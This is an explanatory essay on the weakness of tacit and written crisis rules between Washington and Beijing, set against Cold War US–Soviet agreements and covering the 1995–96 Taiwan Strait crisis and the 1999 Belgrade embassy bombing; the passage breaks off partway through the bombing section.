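# The US–China crisis record since 1995 and the weakness of tacit rules between Washington and Beijing

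## What tacit rules are, and which rules Washington and Moscow shared

The United States and the People's Republic of China have had full diplomatic relations since 1979. Since 1995 they have been through a missile crisis over Taiwan, the American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade, a collision between a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane, many close encounters at sea and in the air, and the flight of a Chinese balloon that an American pilot shot down off the Atlantic coast. In several of these episodes, Chinese officials did not take calls from Washington.

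During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union faced each other with enormous nuclear arsenals and backed opposite sides in wars on three continents. They still developed rules for handling encounters between their forces, some in treaties and some unspoken. Washington and Beijing have fewer such rules. This gap matters for ships and aircraft, and it may come to matter for AI restraint, meaning a state's choice not to build, deploy or use an AI capability it could have because it expects its rival to do the same.

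### Tacit rules, written rules and crisis channels

A tacit rule is a limit that both sides keep, and expect each other to keep, without having agreed to it in words. For example, two households that share a thin wall might both stop playing music at ten at night without ever discussing it. This is a rule because each household would be annoyed if the other played music at midnight, and would expect the other to retaliate if it did so itself. If both families merely happened to go to bed early, there would be no rule. The standard military example is the absence of open battle between American and Soviet troops, who spent four decades within range of each other.

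A written rule is a limit or procedure that two states have put into an agreement, legally binding or not. Their shared rules are the tacit and written rules between them. A crisis channel is any standing arrangement for urgent contact between governments or armed forces. A hotline is one kind of crisis channel. The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* describes it as a quick link between heads of state, though defence ministries have hotlines too.

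In *Understanding the Historical Record*, a study of Chinese and American crisis behaviour, Swaine reserves the word "crisis" for confrontations in which core interests are at stake, time is short and the parties believe that significant military conflict could follow. A near crisis involves time pressure and a clash of interests but no realistic prospect of war. Swaine counts the Belgrade bombing and the 2001 collision as near crises and the Taiwan Strait confrontation of 1995–96 as a full crisis, although many American officials apparently thought it was less than that.

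A tacit rule is unwritten and no court enforces it, so it lasts only where the circumstances favour it. Each side must be able to see what the other does. The limit must be easy to recognise without discussion. Between neighbours, "no music after ten" can work where "not too loud" would not, and for armies a river, a coastline or the difference between firing and not firing can serve as the limit. The two sides must meet repeatedly, since the prospect of later retaliation is much of what keeps each of them to the rule. Both must be better off with the rule than without it. Each must also control its own people. If a teenager plays loud music while the parents are away, the neighbours cannot tell whether the rule has ended or has only been broken once.

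Armed forces are particularly exposed to that last difficulty, because a pilot can hardly tell whether the pilot of another aircraft is reckless or under orders. Swaine's principles of crisis management, adapted from the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston, include direct and trusted channels, clear signals, and strict control by political leaders over their forces. He also describes a bias that makes slips more dangerous, in which hard-liners tend to blame an adversary's bad behaviour on its character but their own on the situation the adversary created.

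Putting a rule in writing makes some of these conditions easier to meet. A written rule can define a limit that would otherwise be vague, and regular meetings let each side say which incidents were accidents. Writing a rule down helps much less when only one side gains from it.

### What the superpowers left unwritten

The most important rule between Washington and Moscow was that their forces did not fight each other openly. The United Nations Charter already forbade aggression, but it did not keep either power out of other wars, so it can hardly explain the restraint by itself. The restraint was also incomplete. Soviet pilots flew against American ones in the Korean War, in aircraft with Chinese or North Korean markings, and Washington and Moscow both kept quiet about it. An Air University review of a naval history recounts that confrontations in the air were common in the 1950s because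 American aircraft flew along the Soviet border, and sometimes inside it, to find Soviet radars. Soviet forces shot some of them down. The two governments avoided combat that either would have had to acknowledge and answer.

Two other limits were similar. Neither power used a nuclear weapon after 1945, even in wars it was losing to opponents who had none. From the mid-1960s, each also tolerated the other's reconnaissance satellites overhead. They put this practice in writing in the arms control agreements of 1972, promising not to interfere with each other's technical means of checking compliance.

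Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, argued in SpaceNews that "formal and tacit understandings" on nuclear weapons and space helped to keep the Cold War from becoming a shooting war. He may well be right, but the claim is hard to test because fear of nuclear retaliation would have produced much of the same caution without any rules, and historians have no second Cold War to compare it with.

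### The hotline of 1963

The written rules are easier to trace. Washington proposed rapid communication between heads of government in April 1962 and Moscow followed in July, each as part of a sweeping plan for general disarmament. The Cuban missile crisis that October changed this approach, and in December American diplomats proposed smaller measures that the two sides could take up one at a time. On 20 June 1963, Charles Stelle and Semyon Tsarapkin signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) that set up a direct link "for use in time of emergency". In a statement that day, Kennedy (1963) called it "a limited but practical step forward".

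The link consisted of teleprinters in the two capitals, with no telephone, connected by a telegraph cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki and a reserve radio circuit through Tangier. Washington wrote in English and Moscow in Russian. According to *Modernizing Sino-U.S. Confidence-Building Measures* (Witherspoon, Wichterman and Singh 2024), the planners avoided live speech because they thought tone and hasty translation could make a crisis worse, and because the voice encryption of the time was not good enough. Each government had to keep its end running continuously and deliver messages to its leader promptly, since a line is of little use if messages arrive late.

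During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, the Americans used the hotline to explain the movements of their fleet in the Mediterranean. The two sides exchanged nineteen messages. Witherspoon and colleagues, drawing on a study of the exchange, report that Premier Alexei Kosygin came away with more respect for President Lyndon Johnson, whom the Soviets had thought impulsive. The leaders used the hotline again during the 1973 Arab–Israeli war. A hotline can also carry threats, and Henry Kissinger later acknowledged that heated American messages had raised tension in a few exchanges, including one during the India–Pakistan war of 1971. The hotline's value also depended on both sides using it sparingly. When President Jimmy Carter once used it outside a crisis, the Soviets were alarmed and asked him not to do it again.

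### The naval agreement of 1972

The central text for ships and aircraft was the Incidents at Sea Agreement, or INCSEA. In the 1960s the Soviet navy grew quickly under Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, and its ships and planes began to meet American ones all over the world. The naval historian David Winkler attributes the resulting incidents to this build-up, according to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute. Crews on both sides flew low over each other's ships, shouldered them aside and rehearsed attacks on them. Soviet warships collided with the destroyer USS *Walker* in the Sea of Japan while the destroyer was trying to keep them away from an aircraft carrier. On 25 May 1968 a Soviet bomber made several close passes of another carrier, the USS *Essex*, then crashed into the Norwegian Sea while attempting one more, killing its whole crew.

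Washington had proposed talks two months before that crash. Moscow accepted only in November 1970, the year the Soviet navy showed its new reach in an exercise with more than 200 ships. According to Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, the negotiations took just two sessions of nine days each, one in Moscow in late 1971 and one in Washington the following May, and went quickly because naval staffs did the work and kept it out of public political attention. Pedrozo (2012) argues in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* that the Soviet admirals also had their own reason to want the agreement, which gave them a relationship with their American counterparts that the Red Army did not have. Gorshkov and John Warner, the American navy secretary, signed it during the Moscow summit of May 1972.

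Pedrozo, a former US Navy lawyer, and the Federation of American Scientists give the main provisions:

- Ships near one another stay well clear to avoid collision and do not hinder the other side's formations.
- A ship on surveillance duty keeps a safe distance and avoids "embarrassing or endangering" the ship it is watching.
- Crews do not simulate attacks, launch objects towards passing ships or light up their bridges.
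- Pilots approach with great caution, especially when a ship is launching or recovering aircraft, and perform no aerobatics over ships.
- Each side gives notice, normally three to five days ahead, of anything it plans that could endanger ships or aircraft.
- Information about incidents goes through the naval attachés in the two capitals, and the two sides meet every year to review how the agreement is working.

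A protocol of May 1973 extended the ban on simulated attacks to non-military ships. The agreement did not limit the size of either fleet, its weapons or where it could sail. The text also does not define "well clear" in metres, so captains had to use their judgement, and the two navies could easily have come to interpret the term differently. The yearly review was the place to resolve such differences.

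The review went ahead in 1980 despite the strain in relations. Soviet forces had invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and Washington was cutting its contacts with Moscow. In April the Americans counted six Soviet violations in eight days around the USS *Harlan County*, a landing ship they had sent to watch anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea, and two more incidents followed. Senior officers wanted to postpone the review due in Moscow in May. Winkler (2022) recounts in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* that a Pentagon lawyer named Cifrino objected. He argued that postponement could let the Soviets claim that the Americans had breached the agreement, and that the review existed to deal with violations. He prevailed, and the delegation went to Moscow, where it raised the *Harlan County* and declined the more lavish entertainment. Its Soviet hosts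 kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

The reviews continued through the early 1980s on what Winkler calls a "saltines and seltzer" footing. In 1983 John Lehman, Ronald Reagan's navy secretary, told reporters that when a pattern of Soviet harassment appeared, the Americans raised it at the next meeting "and those practices stopped". After Soviet complaints, the US Navy had also changed how its fighters joined up with Soviet bombers. Lehman's account carries some weight because he was building up the American fleet to confront the Soviet one and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the benefits of an agreement with Moscow.

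Figures on INCSEA's effect are scarce. Pedrozo reports that incidents fell from one hundred a year to forty within two years of the agreement taking effect. He takes the figure from a 2009 article by Eric McVadon, a retired rear admiral, and does not say what counted as an incident. Relations were also thawing in those years, so part of the fall might have happened anyway. The war of October 1973 is better evidence, since nearly 150 American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean in support of opposite sides and had no serious incident. Pedrozo gives INCSEA part of the credit, even though his article argues against signing such an agreement with China.

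The best-known failure came in February 1988, when Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships off Crimea. The Americans claimed a right of innocent passage through waters that the Soviet Union regarded as closed to foreign warships. Rules about safe handling could not settle whether the ships had a right to be there. The two governments dealt with that question in a separate joint statement on the law in September 1989.

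On 12 June 1989 the chiefs of the two militaries signed another written agreement, one that applied beyond the sea. The United Nations published its text in 1990 as *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities*. It covers four things that forces might do when close to each other in peacetime: straying into the other's territory by accident or under duress, using lasers in a way that could injure people or damage equipment, hampering the other side inside an area that both have marked for special caution, and interfering with its command networks. The annexes specify even the radio frequencies that crews should use, and a joint military commission was to meet at least once a year. The agreement took effect on 1 January 1990, less than two years before the Soviet Union ceased to exist, so there was little time to see how well it worked between the two militaries. INCSEA remained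 in use after the Soviet collapse. The U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2018 Statement* (2018) reports that American and Russian officers were still holding the yearly review in Moscow in July 2018.

### What Washington and Beijing had in early 1995

The United States and China had no counterpart to these written rules on military encounters. Witherspoon and colleagues date the first American proposal for a direct line to 1971, when Richard Nixon's administration raised it with Premier Zhou Enlai, along with an agreement on preventing accidental nuclear war, and received no reply. The earliest hotlines and encounter rules between the two countries listed in the International Crisis Group's *Risky Competition* (2022) date from 1998. In early 1995, an American commander worried about a Chinese warship could turn to the ordinary international collision regulations, and an official in Washington could call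 an embassy, but there was no military crisis channel with the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, which answer to the Communist Party. Chinese and Taiwanese forces did keep one tacit rule, staying on their own sides of an unofficial median line down the Taiwan Strait.

The two governments did have a set of documents about Taiwan, the island about 180 kilometres off the Chinese coast over which they were most likely to fight. Japan ruled Taiwan from 1895 to 1945, then handed it over to the Republic of China, which governed the mainland at the time. In 1949 the Communists won the Chinese civil war and founded the People's Republic, and the defeated government moved to Taipei and kept its old name. Beijing has never governed Taiwan, but it regards the island as part of its territory and reserves the right to take it by force. The United States does not recognise Taiwan as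 an independent country, but it holds that Taiwan's status must be settled peacefully, sells Taipei defensive weapons and leaves open whether it would itself fight.

Three joint communiqués record how much Washington and Beijing had agreed on. In the 1972 communiqué, the United States acknowledged that Chinese on both sides of the strait held that there was one China and that Taiwan was part of it, and said it did not challenge this. In the second, which took effect on 1 January 1979, Washington recognised the People's Republic as the sole legal government of China and again "acknowledged" the Chinese position on Taiwan. The Chinese text uses a verb closer to "recognise", and the two governments have interpreted the sentence differently ever since. In the August 1982 communiqué, the United States said it intended to reduce its arms sales to Taiwan gradually.

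The Taiwan Relations Act, which Congress passed in 1979, is in tension with the communiqués. It provides for sales of defensive arms to Taiwan and declares that any attempt to decide the island's future by other than peaceful means would be of grave concern to the United States. American officials treat the act as binding law and the communiqués as statements of policy. Beijing sees the communiqués as the US commitment, which a domestic statute like the act cannot override.

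These are written rules of a kind, but they cover status rather than conduct. They contain no procedure for ships or aircraft and no arrangement for emergency calls. Even on status, the limit was hard to recognise. The 1979 communiqué allowed Americans to keep unofficial relations with the people of Taiwan but did not define what would make a visit by one of the island's leaders official.

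## The Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96

In 1995 Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, wanted to give a speech at Cornell University, where he had been a graduate student. No president of Taiwan had visited the United States since Washington recognised Beijing in 1979. In April the American secretary of state, Warren Christopher, told China's foreign minister, Qian Qichen, that a visa for Lee would be inconsistent with Washington's unofficial relationship with Taiwan. As Ross recounts in *The 1995–96 Taiwan Strait Confrontation* (2000), Christopher mentioned growing support in Congress for the visit but did not suggest that the policy might change.

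The Clinton administration reversed its position on Lee's visa within weeks. In 1994 a research institute funded by Lee's Nationalist Party had hired a Washington lobbying firm on a three-year, $4.5 million contract, and the firm had lobbied Congress for the visa. In May 1995 the Senate voted 97 to 1 in favour of the visit, and the House of Representatives supported it without dissent. President Bill Clinton gave way and approved the visa on 22 May.

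The administration did not mean to signal a new policy on Taiwan. Winston Lord, the State Department's senior official for East Asia, called the decision a "tactical change". Chinese leaders saw it as the latest in a series of steps, after the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan in 1992 and an upgrade of unofficial contacts in 1994. They knew that Congress had forced Clinton to act, but in Ross's account they cared about the direction of US policy, regardless of who was behind it. Lee's speech in June, with its repeated references to the "Republic of China on Taiwan", angered them further.

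The reversal also made American assurances less useful. Gunness and Saunders (2022), in *Averting Escalation and Avoiding War*, report that senior Chinese diplomats believed they had a clear American commitment and had told the party leadership so. When Clinton changed his mind, the diplomats lost credibility at home. From then on, Chinese leaders answered verbal assurances from Washington with demands for "concrete actions".

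### The missile tests of July 1995

Beijing first cancelled a visit by its defence minister, suspended talks on arms proliferation and human rights, and called its ambassador home on 16 June. The PLA then presented military options to a small group of leaders around President Jiang Zemin. According to a declassified American intelligence report that Gunness and Saunders cite, the leadership chose missile tests, which were not the most aggressive option, and the decision was reportedly not unanimous.

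On 18 July China's state news agency announced that the PLA would fire missiles into a closed area of sea northeast of Taiwan. Over four days from 21 July, the PLA fired six DF-15 ballistic missiles, which have a range of 600 kilometres. Gunness and Saunders put the closed area about 130 kilometres from the island, while Ross puts the tests about 160 kilometres away. The PLA did not contact American or Taiwanese forces directly, so China signalled its intent through the press notice and the launches. A foreign ministry spokesperson said China wanted to make Washington "realize the importance" of relations with Beijing. The tests were also meant to warn Taiwan that a formal declaration of independence would bring war.

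American officials thought that Beijing, as the offended party, needed to vent, so they kept their criticism mild. When Christopher met Qian in Brunei on 1 August, he handed over a confidential letter from Clinton to Jiang. It said that Clinton opposed independence for Taiwan and did not support two Chinas or a Taiwanese seat at the United Nations. American presidents since Richard Nixon had privately given much the same assurances. Christopher added orally that future visits by Taiwan's leaders would be "personal, unofficial, and rare". China wanted a fourth joint communiqué, but Christopher refused.

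The PLA held more exercises in August, and then Peter Tarnoff, an under secretary of state, went to Beijing. By American accounts, he repeated what Christopher had said, but Qian later wrote that Tarnoff offered more concrete restrictions on visits, which basically satisfied China. Nobody had put the promise in writing, so each government could keep its own version.

Clinton and Jiang met in New York on 24 October. Jiang had wanted a state visit to Washington but got an unofficial meeting and no new American commitment on Taiwan. Lord and his colleagues left believing the visa dispute was settled. Ross, who interviewed Chinese policy analysts in Beijing over several years, concludes that China had only shelved it until it had more leverage.

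### Autumn exercises and American silence

The PLA rehearsed an amphibious landing on Dongshan, an island off the mainland coast, in an exercise that ended on 23 November, nine days before Taiwan's legislative election. About 17,000 troops and 300 vessels took part, and Beijing declared that the exercise was aimed at Taiwan. The Nationalists barely kept their majority, while the New Party, which leaned towards unification, did well. Chinese leaders seem to have concluded that the pressure had worked.

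Washington said almost nothing in public. Joseph Nye, an assistant secretary of defence who was in Beijing that month, told Chinese officials privately that the exercises were counterproductive. A Chinese analyst asked him what the United States would do if the mainland attacked Taiwan. Nye answered that it would depend on the circumstances, and recalled that in 1950 Washington had said it would stay out of Korea and had then quickly gone in.

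The administration kept quiet because officials recognised that the broken assurance had helped cause the trouble, and because they wanted Taiwan to learn that its "actions have consequences", as one of them told Ross. Chinese leaders took the silence to mean that Washington was not interested in their threats, and decided the next exercise would have to be more provocative. Gunness and Saunders add that the PLA came to think an American military response was unlikely.

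On 19 December 1995 the aircraft carrier USS *Nimitz* sailed through the Taiwan Strait, the first American carrier to do so since 1979. American officials said the ship was avoiding bad weather, and they believed Beijing had not noticed. In late January Taiwan's government told the press about the passage, which then looked like a show of American support, though it was not intended as one.

### The remark about Los Angeles

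Threats also reached Washington through private visitors. Chas Freeman, a former American diplomat and defence official, returned from meetings in Beijing in October 1995 with a warning that the PLA was going to attack Taiwan. He also reported a remark by a senior Chinese official that the United States would not intervene "because you value Los Angeles more than you value Taipei".

The remark became notorious in the United States as a nuclear threat against an American city. On a milder interpretation, the official was explaining that American nuclear threats would no longer work because China could now retaliate and Washington would not take that risk for Taiwan. The wording fits both interpretations, and both assume that China could destroy Los Angeles, but only the first implies that China might strike without an American nuclear attack. Gunness and Saunders treat the remark as a sign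 of a widespread belief in the PLA that the Americans would back down because China had more at stake over Taiwan. They think this belief may have contributed to China's misjudgement of what Washington would do in March.

American analysts discounted many of the threats they heard that winter because the PLA lacked the means to carry them out. It had missiles, but its navy was far from capable of an invasion. A CIA task force set up in January 1996 judged that China was preparing a show of force. One interviewee recalled a single dissenter, the intelligence officer responsible for warning, who thought the PLA might try to close Taiwan's ports.

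### March 1996

In early 1996 the PLA gathered more than 100,000 troops in Fujian, the province across the strait from Taiwan. In early March, Beijing announced missile tests in waters near Taiwan's two main ports, Keelung in the north and Kaohsiung in the south. Ross puts one of the target areas barely twenty miles (about 32 kilometres) from Keelung. His Chinese interviewees said the leadership had studied the distances carefully and decided tests farther away would have no effect. Taiwan was to hold its first direct presidential election on 23 March. Beijing expected Lee to win, but it hoped to frighten voters away from independence, make Lee more careful afterwards and push Washington into publicly opposing independence.

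The PLA fired three missiles early on 8 March, still 7 March in Washington. Liu Huaqiu, a Chinese vice foreign minister, was there for prearranged talks with Anthony Lake, the national security adviser. Christopher and the defence secretary, William Perry, joined them for dinner that evening. Perry told Liu that missiles "bracketing Taiwan" were "reckless", and that the United States had more than enough military power to protect its interests in the region and was prepared to demonstrate this. He also warned of "grave consequences" if China attacked Taiwan. Liu said that China had no intention of using force against the island. The Americans were not sure whether to believe him, although their intelligence agencies had reached the same conclusion.

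Lake spent the next day in talks with Liu and described the administration's plans for better relations with China. Wu (2008), in *Managing Crisis and Sustaining Peace between China and the United States*, reports that these plans especially interested the Chinese side, citing Li Daoyu, then China's ambassador, who was in the room. Liu had heard both a threat and an offer within two days, but neither stopped the exercises. On 9 March Beijing announced a further round, with live ammunition.

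Perry proposed sending an aircraft carrier through the strait. General John Shalikashvili, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted to keep American ships farther from China's coastal weapons, and officials at the State Department and the National Security Council preferred something less provocative. At a meeting in Perry's office that weekend, senior officials agreed to send two carrier battle groups and keep them outside the strait. The USS *Independence* went to waters east of Taiwan. The *Nimitz* sailed from the Persian Gulf at a deliberately slow pace and came only as far as the seas near the Philippines.

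The carriers were meant to show Beijing that Washington would not accept an attempt to settle Taiwan's future by force. The administration was equally concerned that its Asian allies might doubt American promises if it did nothing. More than a hundred journalists were aboard the *Independence*, and some broadcast from the ship. Washington may also have privately assured Beijing that the carriers would stay out of the strait. A senior PLA officer told Wu in 2006 that it had. Wu names no second source, but the officer's account fits with where the ships went.

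The deployment surprised many Chinese leaders. They feared that Lee would treat it as permission to go further, and some policymakers were angry because China had already said that it would not attack. The American carriers off the coast reminded them of the foreign gunboats of the nineteenth century. The PLA fired a fourth missile on 13 March and went ahead with landing exercises around Pingtan, on the Fujian coast. There were rumours that it would seize one of the small islands Taiwan holds near the mainland, but Chinese officials privately assured Washington that the exercises would not go beyond Pingtan. Bad weather cut the landings short. Lee won the election with 54 per cent of the vote, and the Chinese troops went back to their bases.

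### Contact between Washington and Taipei

Washington also had to manage Taiwan, which could have started a fight or made one harder to avoid. Gunness and Saunders studied this side of the crisis for the Pentagon. They interviewed 17 former American officials and experts and 12 Taiwanese counterparts, and checked these accounts against classified reports from the time. They found that Washington and Taipei exchanged intelligence routinely but hardly coordinated their policies until the last two weeks of the crisis.

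As the United States has no embassy in Taiwan, most messages went through the two sides' unofficial offices in Taipei and Washington. The office in Taipei had good access to Lee, though he tended to make up his own mind. The Washington channel worked badly. Lord blamed Taiwan's representative, Benjamin Lu, for Lee's Cornell speech and refused to see him for several months. Lu's office had shown the State Department the speech only the day before Lee gave it. The Pentagon and Taiwan's military mission had a separate channel, used mostly for arms sales. In early 1996 the Pentagon used it to invite a Taiwanese general, Shuai Hua-min, who travelled alone to Washington to explain his forces' rules for opening fire. The deputy defence secretary told him that Taiwan must "not fire the first shot".

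The most important contact was an improvised, secret meeting in New York on 11 March, after the carriers had their orders. Tarnoff and Lake's deputy, Sandy Berger, met Ding Mou-shih, the head of Taiwan's National Security Council. No one at the unofficial offices was told except one Taiwanese deputy, who brought food to the room. Taipei had learned about the carriers only just before the press did. Berger explained why they were coming and asked Taiwan to call off its own planned exercises, avoid provoking hard-liners in Beijing and stop lobbying Congress. Ding agreed to delay Taiwan's exercises and asked for a carrier to stay nearby after China's landing exercises ended. According to one American interviewee, Washington told the Chinese embassy the reason for the meeting, and the embassy did not object.

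Weak coordination between Washington and Taipei left one dangerous gap, which concerned the small islands near the mainland. Taiwanese officers feared for them, and at one point believed they had intelligence of a PLA plan to seize one called Dongju. The garrison would have fought back with full force, and Taipei might have felt obliged to retake the island. American analysts agreed that the PLA could capture such an island overnight but thought it unlikely to try, and policymakers in Washington gave little thought to how Taiwan would react. As a precaution, Taiwanese officers visited the garrisons to go over the rules for opening fire, and troops there stopped practising with heavy artillery in case a stray shell started a battle. One interviewee said that the air force had also turned off its encryption so that the PLA could listen in and know that Taiwan was ready.

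Gunness and Saunders conclude that these failures did little damage because China was not planning to attack. The New York meeting became regular talks between Washington and Taipei, known as the "special channel".

### The dispute over who gained

Ross argues that both sides succeeded because they wanted different things. In his terms, China practised coercive diplomacy, threatening Washington and Taipei until they changed their policies, while the United States practised deterrence, using force to protect its reputation for standing by its partners. China's main gain came later, in 1997, when the American government said publicly for the first time that it did not support independence for Taiwan. In Shanghai in June 1998, Clinton became the first president to say so himself. Washington also restricted transit visits by Taiwanese leaders. The United States gained because Chinese planners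 now had to assume that it would almost certainly intervene if China used force against Taiwan.

Ross argued against scholars such as John Garver and Arthur Waldron. By his summary, they held that China had coerced Clinton into turning against Taiwan's independence and that Washington needed a tougher policy. Ross thought it better to avoid mistakes like the visa, which had led both countries into a confrontation neither needed.

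Taiwan's election supports a less favourable view of China's performance. Lee won easily, and Gunness and Saunders note that many observers thought Beijing's attacks on him had increased his vote. The outspoken pro-independence candidate, Peng Ming-min, received only 21 per cent, which Ross counts as a partial success for China. The missiles made Taipei more cautious for a time, but Lee soon resumed his campaign for a United Nations seat, and in 1999 he described relations with the mainland as "special state-to-state".

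China's gains in Washington are harder to assess. Clinton's public statements were new, but their content was close to that of his private letter of August 1995. They were a little weaker, since the letter "opposed" independence and the statements said only that Washington did "not support" it. Lake had also described the plan for better relations to Liu before the carriers had their orders, so some of the improvement that followed might have happened without the March missiles. But the earlier exercises may have helped to prompt that plan, and Ross's interviews show that Chinese analysts believed force had worked. The American success is clearer, because Chinese planning changed afterwards in the way Washington had intended, although it also changed in ways Washington did not want.

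### Limits that both sides kept

Both governments held back in ways that no agreement required. China's missiles fell in sea areas that Beijing had announced beforehand, and none interfered with shipping to or from Taiwan. The PLA had also closed an area east of the island that it could have reached only by firing over Taiwan, but it never used that area. Ross suggests that the earlier launches had achieved their purpose, or that the carriers had made Chinese leaders more cautious. The Americans stayed out of the strait, and Chinese leaders noticed how slowly the *Nimitz* was moving. Wu believes that sending the carriers into the strait would very likely have provoked a further Chinese response, perhaps more missiles or submarine manoeuvres.

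These limits were easy to recognise, but they did not become tacit rules, because there is little sign that either side expected the other to keep to them next time. The private assurances about Pingtan and the carriers covered one set of exercises and one deployment. The *Nimitz* had gone through the strait three months earlier, and another carrier, the USS *Kitty Hawk*, did so in November 2007. In August 2022 Japan's defence ministry reported that Chinese missiles appeared to have flown over Taiwan. The limits of 1996 are better described as caution during a single crisis, when each government wanted to make a point without starting a war.

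American and Chinese forces did not fire on each other and have not fought since. This restraint predated the crisis, and fear of nuclear war may be enough to explain it, as with Washington and Moscow.

### What each military learned

Washington and Beijing agreed on their first crisis channels in 1998, but their armed forces had already begun preparing for a war over Taiwan. The PLA learned that it had to plan for American intervention. It deployed more missiles in Fujian because they were the one conventional weapon the United States could not defeat. In 1996 China also began negotiating to buy Russian *Sovremenny* destroyers, whose anti-ship missiles might make an American president hesitate before sending carriers again. Ross allows that China might have bought such weapons anyway, but thinks the crisis affected the pace, quantity and quality of its purchases. Over the following decades,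 China built up many weapons designed to keep American forces at a distance or make it dangerous for them to approach.

The Pentagon came to see Taiwan as the most likely cause of a major war involving the United States, which affected its budgets and choice of weapons. Interest in missile defence grew, including in cooperating with Taiwan on it. American officers, alarmed by how little they had communicated with Taiwan's forces, began regular talks with them about what each side would do in a war. The American and Chinese militaries each prepared for the next crisis in ways that made the other more suspicious.

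China's build-up also ended the confidence that it could not invade Taiwan, which had made the first crisis safer. In 1996 American and Taiwanese analysts could agree that China was bluffing about an invasion because it was not capable of one. By 2022 the PLA kept near Taiwan much of what it would need for an attack, and one interviewee told Gunness and Saunders that it had become hard to tell Chinese coercion from preparations to invade.

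## The first hotline and the 1999 Belgrade embassy bombing

After the missile crisis, Washington and Beijing began to build some of the communication channels they had lacked. At a summit in Washington in October 1997, Clinton and Jiang agreed to set up a telephone line between the two leaders, which Clinton said would "make it easier to confer at a moment's notice", according to a text of his remarks from the USC US-China Institute. They also agreed on an arrangement between their armed forces to reduce the risk of miscalculation at sea. Both were in place by the summer of 1998. In May 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and Jiang did not speak to Clinton for nearly a week.

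### The telephone line and the maritime agreement

According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the two foreign ministers signed the agreement on a "Direct Secure Telephone Link" during Secretary of State Madeleine Albright's visit to China in the spring of 1998. Clinton first used the line on 25 May. The Christian Science Monitor's *Clinton to China* reports that he and Jiang talked for 40 minutes about South Asia, where India had just tested nuclear weapons. This was an easy first use of the line, since both leaders were worried about the same thing and wanted to talk.

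Unlike the Washington–Moscow link of 1963, which carried written messages, the new US–China telephone line worked only if the other side accepted the call. The line also lacked clear working procedures, as Swaine points out in *Sino-American Crisis Management and the U.S.-Japan Alliance*, so each government could decide what a call meant and when to take one.

The American defence secretary, William Cohen, and his Chinese counterpart, Chi Haotian, signed the maritime agreement, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), in Beijing on 19 January 1998. Its text, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety*, provides for annual meetings, normally of two or three days, with an admiral or general leading each delegation. The two sides choose the agenda by consensus. Suggested topics include search and rescue, how ships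 should communicate when they meet, and how to interpret the ordinary rules of navigation. Working groups of experts can study these topics between meetings, and the two sides can agree to hold special meetings on specific concerns.

Unlike INCSEA, the MMCA contains no rules of conduct for ships or aircraft. It does not require captains to stay well clear of each other, forbid simulated attacks, or oblige either side to report an incident or answer an urgent message. It did provide for a yearly meeting like INCSEA's, which its members could in principle have used to write such rules. The first was planned for July 1998.

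The White House's *Achievements of U.S.-China Summit* (1998) lists another promise, made during Clinton's visit to Beijing in June 1998, that neither country would target its strategic nuclear weapons at the other. The document mentions no way to verify it.

### How the embassy became a target

Relations were already poor by the spring of 1999. In March, the American-led NATO alliance began bombing Yugoslavia to stop its repression of ethnic Albanians in Kosovo. China condemned the campaign as a violation of Yugoslav sovereignty. According to Wu, it also feared that the United States might one day attack China on the pretext of protecting minorities in Xinjiang. In April, Premier Zhu Rongji went to Washington hoping to agree on terms for China to join the World Trade Organization, but Clinton rejected his offer at the last minute. Republicans in Congress were also accusing China of nuclear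 espionage.

Shortly before midnight on 7 May, a B-2 bomber from a base in Missouri dropped five 2,000-pound satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The bombs killed three journalists, Shao Yunhuan and a young married couple, Xu Xinghu and Zhu Ying, and injured about twenty embassy staff. The account of the weapons comes from *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (1999), the report that Pickering, an American under secretary of state, delivered in Beijing on 17 June. Wu says two B-2s took part.

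George Tenet, the director of the CIA, explained the mistake to the House Intelligence Committee on 22 July. His testimony, the CIA's *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999), begins in March, when intelligence officers considered bombing the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, a Yugoslav agency that supported the war effort. They had its street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but the air force needed exact coordinates. In April an intelligence officer consulted three maps, none of which showed the directorate or had the Chinese embassy in the right place.

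The officer then estimated the directorate's position with a method that the US military teaches for finding distant points on land. As Pickering explained to the Chinese, the officer started from the known addresses of three buildings about a mile to the east, including the Hyatt hotel. The officer drew parallel lines from them to Bulevar Umetnosti and assumed that the house numbers there ran the same way as on the street where the three buildings stood. They did not, and the officer arrived at the location of the Chinese embassy, some 300 metres from the real directorate.

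Analysts next searched military and intelligence databases for embassies, hospitals and other protected sites near the target. China had moved its embassy in 1996, but the databases still listed it at the old address, about four miles away. Checking several of them did not help because they shared the outdated information. American diplomats had visited the new building, and its address was in the phone book, but no one had entered that address in the databases.

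The reviews that followed were also flawed. Participants in three meetings at the CIA discussed the target without asking how the officer had located it. Reviewers at the US European Command compared the coordinates only with what a mapping analyst had entered in the database, so the check was circular. They also looked at satellite images but saw no flag or seal on the building.

One intelligence officer doubted the target, though he did not know it was an embassy. He had heard of the proposal by chance and remembered that the directorate was a block away from the building on the target sheet. On 4 May he telephoned the task force in Naples that was handling the target. That evening he found information that supported him, but he left for a training course without passing it on. When he returned on the afternoon of 7 May, he learned that the building was on that night's target list. He called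 Naples again when the bomber was already on its way. Staff there thought he meant that the building belonged to the directorate but might not be its headquarters.

### Chinese doubts and the press claims

China said it rejected this explanation because American weapons technology ruled out an accident (Los Angeles Times, 1999). This argument is weak, because a precise weapon given the wrong coordinates will hit the wrong building. There were better grounds for suspicion. The embassy's address was public, and the directorate was the only target in the 78-day campaign that the CIA had selected. Tenet called the agency's role in preparing it "precedent-setting".

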